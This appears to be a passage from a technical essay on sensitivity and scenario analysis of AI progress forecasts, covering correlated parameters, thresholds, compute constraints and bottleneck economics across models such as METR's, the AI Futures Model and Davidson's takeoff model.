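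All of this assumes that the parameters are independent, meaning that learning the value of one doesn't help predict another. Analysts often assume independence because they lack better information or, as *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) puts it, out of "sheer expediency".

Suppose that slow automation and slow growth tend to come together, perhaps because an investment slump would cause both. The all-fast and all-slow cases might then have a probability of 40% each, and the two mixed cases 10% each. Each parameter is still equally likely to be fast or slow, so the separate ranges don't change. But the chance of a 13.3-year wait rises from 25% to 40%, and the standard deviation rises from 4.0 to 4.7 years. Sampling the parameters independently would therefore underestimate the risk of a long wait.

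Correlation between parameters can also narrow the range of forecasts. The rate at which automation is rising may be easier to observe than its two causes, the growth of effective compute and 1/v. If automation is rising by 0.9 logits a year, growth of 13x implies a 1/v of about 2.85, and growth of 5x implies about 1.8. Both pairs put 99% automation 5.7 years away. Independent draws would sometimes pair fast growth with a low 1/v or slow growth with a high one, giving waits as short as 3 years or as long as 13, which are inconsistent with the observed rise. METR avoids this by fixing the growth of computing power and the starting growth of software, but anyone who gives software growth a range should check which pairs fit the evidence.

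Sobol indices are hard to interpret when parameters are correlated. In the investment-slump example, the first-order indices are 90% for 1/v and 64% for growth, which add up to more than 150% because knowing either parameter also reveals a good deal about the other. The total indices are 36% and 10%. With independent parameters, they could not be lower than the first-order indices. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes both effects. According to *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008), the first-order index can still be used to identify the parameter whose exact value, if known, would reduce the variance most.

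There are several ways to deal with correlated parameters. One is to choose quantities that are plausibly independent. METR does this for the returns to labour and to computing power by drawing their sum and labour's share of it, then calculating the two exponents. Another is to treat correlated parameters as a group and calculate one index for the group. A third is to use Shapley effects, which divide joint contributions among the parameters involved, so that the shares are never negative and always add up to 100%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares them with Sobol indices.

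### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is the best-documented treatment of correlated parameters in an AI model. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its Full Takeoff Model links software research, chip research, spending and automation. The two central parameters are the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and the gap between that amount and what 20% of tasks would need. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

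Davidson gave most parameters a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. He correlated some parameters in the 10,000 simulations, so that spending in one area of AI tended to grow quickly when spending in others did, and high training requirements tended to come with a large gap and slower growth in investment.

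Davidson also rejected and redrew any combination of parameters that implied AI had already automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, since this contradicted what was known at the time. If training requirements are low and the gap is large, AI should already have been automating much of the economy. Rejecting these draws cut the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. This helps to explain why the median interval across the simulations was 2.9 years, while a single run with every parameter at its best guess gave about 5.

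| Percentile of the simulations | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100%, if 100% comes before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

Davidson thought the correlations were probably too strong, which would make the extreme results too extreme. But no parameter could fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values, which would have the opposite effect.

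To rank the parameters by importance, Davidson went back to varying one at a time between those two values. Training requirements had the largest effect on the interval, followed by the gap, and then by the penalty for running research in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The last two of the seven were how far the remaining human tasks hold research back and how far longer thinking time can replace training. Sarma and colleagues conclude that research automation dominates the model's output. This matches the high rank of the gap, which sets how quickly automation rises, but leaves out training requirements, which ranked first.

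The ranking leaves out combinations of parameters, and the limits that led Davidson to redraw samples tie training requirements to the gap. A second Monte Carlo simulation gives a better idea of how much training requirements matter. Lowering their median by a factor of 100,000, while everything else still varied, moved the median date from 2043 to 2033 and shortened the median interval from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

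Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. Before counting any help from AI, he expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about 5x a year at first and about 2.5x a year later. METR's February 2026 model starts at 13x a year.

### What economists disagree about

Researchers can also divide variance among people's beliefs. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different rates of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners.

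The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with an outstanding record, and 401 members of the public. The researchers had approached 4,866 experts, so those who took part may not be typical. To partly correct for this, the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

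Each participant gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it can do almost any five-day freelance software job; and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants then forecast economic outcomes overall and for each scenario. For some outcomes, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, overall and for the rapid scenario.

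Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's percentiles and worked out what the answers implied for slow and moderate progress combined. They then used the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario]).

The second term, divided by Var(Y), is simply the first-order index of the scenario. They split each term again into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. For the economists, this gave:

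| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Nearly all of the variance that comes from disagreement among them is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The other economic outcomes show the same pattern, which contradicts Cunningham's claim, at least for this sample.

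The scenarios' small share partly reflects how little extra growth these economists expect even from rapid progress. Their median forecast for GDP growth around 2030 was 3.3% a year in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall. An economist who gives rapid progress a probability of 20% instead of 7% would raise her overall forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the sample had included many people who expect rapid AI to bring growth of 30% a year, disagreement about its probability would have mattered much more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the most extreme views in the AI industry may be missing from their sample.

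The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people may imagine different abilities when they read the same scenario, such as faster progress in software than in robotics, though the written explanations suggest that most people deviated from the descriptions in similar ways. Combining slow and moderate progress also adds to the disagreement attributed to economics, because disagreement over which of the two is more likely then counts as disagreement within a scenario. Combining them probably matters little for GDP, since the economists' medians for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points of growth. Even a 43-point difference in the probability of slow progress, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles, shifts expected growth by only a quarter of a point, compared with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the pooled forecasts.

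The analysis leaves out 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because their overall and rapid-scenario answers could not be reconciled.

### Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

Correlation causes the most trouble when someone breaks an outcome into steps, estimates a probability for each, and multiplies. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the outcome. That is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the others.

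Suppose instead that all ten depend on investment. In half of the possible futures money is plentiful and each step has a 95% chance of success, and in the other half it is scarce and each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all ten succeed is 31%, almost three times the product. Success at the early steps is evidence that money is plentiful, so after nine successes the chance of the tenth is about 94%.

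The probability that every step succeeds is the product of conditional probabilities, which is the chance of the first step times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. People who apply this rule often don't raise the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier successes. They can then make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

When steps compete for the same resource, multiplying their probabilities overstates the chance that they all succeed. If two data centres each have a 50% chance of getting the only available grid connection, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both will open, but the true chance is zero.

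A Monte Carlo simulation avoids the need to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. Each run uses one set of parameter values for every step, and the analyst counts the runs in which all the steps succeed. In Tadepalli's simulations, the condition on efficiency holds in 56% of runs and the condition on the share of tasks in 85%. Multiplying these gives 48%, close to the 49% of runs in which both hold. The two conditions share one input, the growth of research inputs, but their other inputs vary independently, so the conditions are only weakly correlated. If a single shared input had dominated both, nearly every run that met the harder condition would also have met the easier one, and both would have held in close to 56% of runs.

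## Finding the thresholds where the outcome changes in kind

Averages over many runs can hide a threshold between two kinds of outcome, so the analyst has to look for it directly. She starts with a sweep, running the model at evenly spaced values of one parameter and noting where the outcome flips. She then runs the model at the midpoint between the two neighboring values where the outcome differs, keeps the half that contains the flip, and repeats. Ten rounds of this bisection narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

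The sweep has to come before bisection because bisection finds only one flip. If a company meets a target only when it gives a middling share of its computing power to experiments, the outcome flips twice as that share rises. If the model draws other parameters at random, the analyst should reuse the same draws at every value tested. Otherwise random noise can look like a threshold.

### Time horizons that double faster and faster

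Suppose an AI's time horizon takes T months to double, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If d is below 1, all future doublings together take

T + Td + Td² + … = T / (1 − d) months.

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, which happens only if d is less than 1. The table uses a T of 4 months and also shows how long the next 14 doublings would take. These would lengthen a 16-hour horizon, about the longest METR can measure reliably, to roughly 130 years of full-time work.

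| d | Next 14 doublings | All future doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 31 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 41 months | 80 months |
| 1 | 56 months | No finite date |
| 1.05 | 78 months | No finite date |
| 1.1 | 112 months | No finite date |

The right-hand column has a threshold at d = 1, but the middle column does not jump there. Whether a parameter has a threshold therefore depends on the output being measured. If a model requires only a long horizon, not an infinite one, its dates shift smoothly as d passes 1.

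A deadline also creates a threshold. The 14 doublings fit into five years at d = 1 but not at d = 1.05. Bisecting between these values shows that they don't fit at 1.025 or 1.0125 but do at 1.00625, and the search soon converges on a threshold of about 1.01.

To map the boundary in two dimensions, the analyst repeats the search for several values of a second parameter. The scenario meets the deadline if d is below about 1.05 when T is 3 months, about 0.98 when T is 5 months, and about 0.95 when T is 6 months. A line through these points separates the combinations of T and d that meet the deadline from those that miss it. This map is more useful than either threshold alone because it shows how much faster the current trend must be to make up for doublings that get harder.

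### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has a parameter much like d, which Kwa calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them, until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of what software can do. The same equations apply throughout, but coding matters less and less because a company with plentiful coders runs short of computing power for experiments.

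The developers use time horizons only for the first milestone. They convert METR's trend from calendar time to effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. This gives the effective compute required for the milestone. They then fit a separate curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, so that it reaches 100% at that level of compute.

The parameter therefore applies to effective compute, not months. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon requires two doublings of effective compute, and each later one requires 0.9 times as many as the one before. All future doublings of the horizon then fit into 20 doublings of effective compute, about a millionfold increase. That takes 5.4 years if effective compute grows 13x a year and 8.6 years if it grows 5x. Even with the parameter at exactly 1, horizon doublings can speed up in calendar time if AI speeds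 up research, or slow down if the supply of chips falters.

According to METR's note, this one parameter can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Other settings give other dates. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, reports that setting the parameter to 1 moves his date from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of recent years, about 4 months, the date comes back to 2030. (The group has since revised its forecasts.)

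In the discussion below the post, one of the model's developers reported that a value of 0.99 gave January 2040. Leaving that parameter unchanged and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. The two settings therefore lie close to the same contour on a map of the two parameters. Both also gave an interval of four years and two months between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. The developer had expected this longer interval because computing power grows more slowly during the second and third stages if they start later. A parameter that describes only time horizons can therefore lengthen a later stage that doesn't directly depend on them.

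Kokotajlo's main reason for a value below 1 is that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. On his reading of the measure, the horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) offers a mechanism. An AI that can notice and recover from its mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last. The post argues that AI has already passed that point on software tasks that are easy to check, but also describes poor judgement and unnoticed mistakes on many other tasks. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely, because it is unclear what a horizon of several years means, for example whether AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with less feedback.

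### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

The model behind *AI 2027* used the simpler form of d, over time. In one version, the horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When a reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also kept the 10% fixed, so their simulations could not show how much the results depended on it.

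Titotal then fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When run backward, the model's equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put the speed-up at between 3% and 30%.

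Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have treated it as uncertain too. They did not accept that this invalidated the conclusion. Lifland had given accelerating horizons a probability of only 45%, and someone who ruled them out but accepted the rest of the model would still get a chance above 10% of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They also found titotal's second curve less plausible than their own. They thought the case for acceleration was strongest at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to ten.

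That last argument is reasonable, but it supports a different equation. It says that the difficulty of a doubling depends on the length of the tasks, whereas in the original curve it depends on how many doublings have occurred since the simulation began. This is why a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds could give almost the same result as one of 15 minutes. A version that Lifland had added, in which acceleration begins only at longer horizons, fits the argument better.

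The shape of the curve also mattered less than how much AI was assumed to contribute before coding is fully automated. With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with accelerating horizons and September 2028 without, a difference of 20 months. The new model gives December 2031. About two of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 come from lowering AI's assumed contribution, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns to software research.

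### When AI research speeds itself up

A similar threshold decides whether AI that does its own research makes faster and faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. In METR's first equation, the yearly improvement in software efficiency S is proportional to labour^α × S^(1 − β) if computing power stays constant. Once AI does all the work, better software means more labour from the same chips. If labour is proportional to S, then

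S′ ∝ S^α × S^(1 − β), so the growth rate S′/S ∝ S^(α − β).

When α is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. When α is smaller, software keeps improving, but growth slows down. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the last, so this factor plays the same role as d did for time horizons.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that labour is proportional to S. An improvement that halves the computation needed for training also lets a company train a more capable model, which is worth more than a second copy of the old one. If doubling S is worth two doublings of labour, the condition changes from α > β to 2α > β. With METR's ranges, α almost never exceeds β, but 2α does in roughly one draw in ten. A reader therefore has to check what a doubling of software means in each model before comparing their exponents.

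Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a model around this condition for Forethought in 2025. They measure software in units of labour, so that any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers counts as one doubling. The simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays fixed. Three parameters drive the results:

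| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals the exponent on labour divided by β, so progress accelerates at first if r is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden split the exponent on labour into two factors. The first is 0.6, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The second is 0.5, because research also needs computing power. Their product is 0.3, so with a β of 0.25, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

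Under their log-uniform distribution, the chance that r exceeds 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, which they round to 60%.

The median is close enough to the threshold that small judgements matter. Davidson and Houlden first estimated r at 1.4 from the history of computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding new methods for ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because ideas should get harder to find by 2030. The doubling was a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from machine-learning experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the same later adjustments, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and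 a factor of 2.5 gives about 1.5.

Acceleration also doesn't last, because in the simulations r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, so the median case speeds up for about two of its 11 orders of magnitude and then slows down. The limit is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimated that a human brain learns using 100 to a million times less computation than the first such AI would need, and that better data and learning methods could add another four to ten orders of magnitude.

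Forethought puts the chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. The chance of acceleration is also about 60%, but that is a different threshold. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so three years of total progress equal six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of 6x is enough for that if the pace holds for the year, and their distribution gives a 60% chance of at least 6x. We can therefore expect a year of very fast progress even if r is below 1, and may not get one with r above 1 if the initial speed-up is small.

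The AI Futures Model has a counterpart to r for research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation if only taste improved, without extra chips or better coding. In Kwa's summary of the model, m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. At Lifland's median settings, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32. The ratio m/β is 0.79, compared with 1.2 for Forethought, and each doubling of AI's effect on research takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings get faster instead.

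The two groups' central estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but both groups give a large chance that the true value is on the other side. The AI Futures Model also lets computing power grow, which can sustain progress in a range where taste alone would not. With Lifland's settings, AI goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years in 43% of simulations, more than the share in which taste alone is enough. Reporting only whether a model crosses the threshold would therefore understate the chance of rapid change.

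### When one limit hides the others

Physical limits also create thresholds, because the scarcest resource determines the pace, however plentiful the others are. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, measured in total arithmetic operations. In the table, the middle value for chips is Epoch AI's own estimate, and the others are midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

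| Constraint | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Delays in computation and communication between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 |

Power has the smallest middle value, which matches the study's conclusion that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Starting from these values, ten times as many chips would make no difference. Ten times as much power would allow a run only 4.5 times as large, because chips would then become the limit. Ten times as much of both would allow a run ten times as large. Someone who varied one constraint at a time would conclude that chips are unimportant, although they account for more than half of the gain from expanding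 both.

The ranges overlap, so the scarcest resource can differ from one simulation to the next. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production, because investors who pay for one will usually pay for the other. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of being sufficient, the chance that both are sufficient would be 25% if the two limits were independent, and about a third if they had a correlation of 0.5.

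The 2024 study didn't consider whether anyone would pay for the training runs. *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, treats investment as the main uncertainty and finds no clear obstacle in power, chips or data before 2030. It projects training runs of about 10^29 operations on current trends, using clusters that cost around 200 billion dollars. This figure is lower than the one from 2024, but it extends a trend rather than estimating a ceiling, so it doesn't mean that the ceiling has fallen. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 2024 study estimated that the best-supplied company could get about 8 gigawatts for one run, with a range from 2 to 45.

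Later evidence suggests that the middle of that range was too low. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027. Not all of that would go to one training run, and the forecast may be too optimistic, but 2027 is three years before the date of the original estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing 4x a year.

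When one constraint loosens, another can become the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs is growing 4x to 5x a year, while the world's installed AI computing power is growing only 2.3x. Both trends can continue for a while because a single run used only about 2.5% of the installed total in 2025. The 2024 study assumed that one run could use at most about 26%. If runs grow 4.5x a year entirely by using more of the world's capacity, they will reach that share after about three and a half years, in early 2029.

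Longer training reduces the need for more chips, because a run that lasts twice as long does twice the computation on the same chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. If runs kept getting longer at that pace, the 26% limit would be about 14 years away instead of three and a half. But companies have reason to avoid very long runs, since better chips and methods appear in the meantime, and Epoch AI thinks the lengthening could end around 2027. A model that treats the growth of computing power as one smooth input would leave out how the length of training affects the demand for chips.

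Construction time is another limit that a yearly growth rate can hide. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to build a very large data centre at one to three years, but some projects take longer, such as Meta's Hyperion cluster, which has a lead time of four to five years. Money that investors commit in 2029 may therefore come too late for a training run in 2030. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text data will run short at about the same time as spending slows. If so, relieving only the data shortage or only the spending shortage would help less than a model with a single constraint suggests.

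For a scenario model, the practical remedy is to give each resource its own equation, take the smallest result in every run, and record which resource set it. The analyst can then report how often each resource is the limit and how much higher the next-lowest limit is.

### Boundaries in many dimensions

Outcomes are easy to map across two parameters, but the AI Futures Model has 33, and testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10^33 runs. Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010, starts instead from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst marks whether each run had the outcome of interest, then searches for a simple description of the region of parameter space where that outcome is common. Bryant and Lempert used it to find the conditions under which a proposed American renewable energy standard would be expensive.

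Their search used the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher developed in the 1990s. PRIM begins with a box that contains all the runs. At each step it cuts a thin slice, often 5% of the remaining runs, from one side of the box, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of remaining runs with the outcome. With 5% slices, about half of the runs remain after 14 cuts. The method is called patient because it cuts thin slices, so that one poor cut has little effect.

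Two measures describe the resulting box. *Coverage* is the share of all runs with the outcome that fall inside it. *Density* is the share of the runs inside it that have the outcome. Cutting usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analyst looks at the series of boxes and picks one that suits the purpose. A planner who wants a warning of every danger needs high coverage, while one who wants conditions that reliably lead to the outcome needs high density. The number of parameters that define the box also matters, since few readers can use a scenario with twelve conditions.

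The condition for accelerating software progress, that α is greater than β, makes a simple test. If an analyst draws α and β independently and evenly between 0 and 1 and runs the model 1,000 times, progress accelerates in about 500 runs. A box with α above 0.5 and β below 0.5 contains about 250 runs. All of them accelerate, so the box's density is 100%, and they are half of all accelerating runs, so its coverage is 50%. Moving the limits to α above one third and β below two thirds gives a box of about 444 runs, of which about 389 accelerate. This raises coverage to 78% and lowers density to 88%.

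No box of this kind can have both full coverage and full density, because the true boundary is diagonal and the box's sides are parallel to the axes. If the analyst adds the ratio α/β to the list of parameters, the single condition α/β > 1 identifies the outcome exactly. It therefore helps to work out from the equations which ratios or products matter, and to include them with the original parameters in the algorithm's input.

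Density, like swings and Sobol indices, depends on the parameter ranges. If the analyst had drawn β only from 0.5 to 1, acceleration would have occurred in about a quarter of the runs instead of half, and the same box would have had a different density. With many parameters and few runs, PRIM can also restrict a parameter that has no real effect. Bryant and Lempert therefore recommend repeating the search on random subsets of the runs and keeping only the conditions that recur.

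## Changing the model to see which results survive

In METR's model, the share of AI research that AI automates follows a logistic curve that never reaches 100%, whatever the parameter values. No sweep or Monte Carlo simulation of the model can therefore produce a run in which AI automates all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% once effective compute is high enough.

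Kwa calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary, but today's measurements could hardly show whether it or a ceiling of 100% is right. If both curves start at 37.5% in January 2026, automation at first rises by about 21 percentage points a year with the lower ceiling and about 22 with the higher one. But with METR's full equations and every parameter in the middle of its range, AI automates 99% of AI research at the end of 2032 under the lower ceiling. Under the higher one, it does so in early 2030 and automates the rest within months. The ceiling isn't one of METR's eight parameters, so no ranking of them could reveal this three-year difference.

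To test whether a result depends on the equations, the analyst has to change them. She can remove a mechanism, add one, or compare models that different people built from different parts. After each change she should adjust the model so that it still matches the present, which is why both curves above start at 37.5%. Otherwise the date may move because of a different starting point rather than the new equation.

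In METR's model, automation frees people to work on the remaining tasks, which speeds up further automation. Removing this loop delays 99% automation by about nine months, from the end of 2032 to autumn 2033. The date therefore depends mostly on growth in computing power and the research workforce, which METR sets in advance, and much less on AI speeding up its own development.

A result becomes more credible each time it holds under a different model structure. But nobody can try every possible equation, so calling a result "unavoidable" means only that it held in every structure tried.

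### Superhuman AI researchers before 2036

Kwa claims in METR's note that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His evidence includes his own model, which omits the most contested parts of the AI Futures Model and still gives a date in 2032.

| Feature | METR's model | AI Futures Model | Effect of METR's choice on the date |
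|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on automation | 100% | 105%, for coding | Later |
| Substitution between tasks | None | Slight (ρ = −2) | Later |
| Growth in capability | Cannot outpace exponential growth unless the inputs do | Time horizons can double faster and faster until the Automated Coder | Later |
| Research taste | Not a separate skill | A separate skill, with about six more parameters | Later |
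| Speed of automated tasks | Never holds research back | At first only somewhat faster than people | Earlier |
| Labour and computing power | Multiply each other (ρ = 0) | Slight complements (ρ = −0.15) | Earlier |

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can substitute for another. When ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. When it is 0, the model multiplies the inputs together, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. The further ρ falls below 0, the more the scarcer input limits output, and at minus infinity production requires both in a fixed proportion.

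Kwa says that only one of his changes, the Cobb-Douglas form, brings the date forward. But his assumption about the speed of automated tasks must also bring it forward, since a task that AI does slowly can still delay a project.

The Cobb-Douglas form probably matters little here. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight and labour grows tenfold while computing power stays the same. Output rises 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) and 2.9-fold with ρ at −0.15. If labour grows a hundredfold, output rises 10-fold and 6.8-fold respectively. The two forms differ completely only when one input grows without limit, because output then also grows without limit under Cobb-Douglas but by at most about 100-fold with ρ at −0.15. According to Kwa, the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the relevant period, and hardly at all in runs that reach 99%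 automation around 2034.

His comparison is good evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require accelerating time horizons, superhuman research taste or complete automation. It is weaker evidence about the assumptions the two models share. METR's path for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, so an error in that path would shift both dates in the same direction. Neither model lets the wider economy affect AI progress.

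The claim fails most easily when that path changes. If growth in computing power drops to 1.25x a year in 2030 instead of 2058, with every other parameter in the middle of its range, 99% automation moves to around the start of 2036. If computing power and the number of researchers both stop growing in 2030, it moves to the late 2050s.

Kwa could reply that these are cases of progress hitting a wall. He describes a wall as slower growth in computing power and labour from about 2030, no breakthroughs in AI design, and nothing new worth spending resources on. But METR's central case already has computing power and labour growing more slowly from about 2030. Without a threshold for how much growth must slow, the exception would let a defender of the claim describe any model with a late date as a model of a wall.

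The claim is also about a different milestone from the one METR calculated. METR's date is for 99% automation, but a Superhuman AI Researcher makes all human researchers unnecessary. If that requires 99.9% automation, the date under METR's full equations is the first half of 2037, even with every parameter in the middle of its range. With a ceiling of 105%, going from 99% to 99.9% takes a few months. The claim therefore depends on the shape of the automation curve above 99%, where nobody has data.

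Changing parameter values alone can also make Kwa's claim fail. With slow automation (1/v = 4.2), even 99% automation doesn't arrive until 2038, and in the AI Futures Model the doubling-difficulty parameter can move the Automated Coder to 2049. The claim would be easier to defend if it specified 99% automation, a minimum growth rate for computing power, and a maximum for 1/v.

### A workshop with ten tasks

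Bottlenecks are also central to the argument over whether AI will bring explosive economic growth, often defined as growth above 30% a year. Consider a workshop in which ten workers each do one of ten equally important tasks. Let y₁ be the amount of the first task that gets done in a day, y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. Each starts at 1, and the workshop's output is

output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀).

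Here ρ is −1. If AI doubles the amount of four of the tasks, output rises from 1 to 10 / (4 × 0.5 + 6) = 1.25. If AI multiplies those four by a thousand, output rises only to 1.67, because the amount of the other six tasks does not change.

The four workers whose tasks AI has taken over could help with the other six tasks, which would then have 1.67 workers each. This would raise output to 1.67 × 1.67, or about 2.8.

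Suppose ρ is below 0, people still do a share h of the tasks, and AI makes the rest practically free. Output then rises to at most h^(1/ρ) times its original level if the displaced workers do nothing, and h^(1/ρ − 1) times if they spread out over the remaining tasks. The table applies these limits to the values of ρ in four models, two of which cover the whole economy.

| ρ | Model with this value | 4 of 10 tasks free, workers idle | 4 of 10 free, workers move | 9 of 10 free, workers idle | 9 of 10 free, workers move |
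|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | METR | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 |
| −2 | AI Futures Model (coding) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 32 |
| −1 | Anthropic's economic scenarios | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.65 | GATE | 2.2 | 3.7 | 35 | 350 |

The choice of ρ changes the result by a factor of about two when four tasks are automated, and by a factor of 35 when nine are. Two economists who disagree about ρ can therefore agree about the next few years but expect very different outcomes in an economy where AI does almost everything.

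These figures are levels of output, and the growth rate depends on how quickly the workshop reaches them. A 2.8-fold increase is growth of about 11% a year if it takes ten years, and 2.6% a year if it takes forty. Any claim that growth will be high once AI can do a given share of tasks therefore depends on an assumption about how fast that share is rising.

### Explosive growth in GATE

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave the basic argument for explosive growth. An economy can add AI workers much faster than human workers, so once AI can do most kinds of work, the workforce can grow as fast as investment allows. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive.

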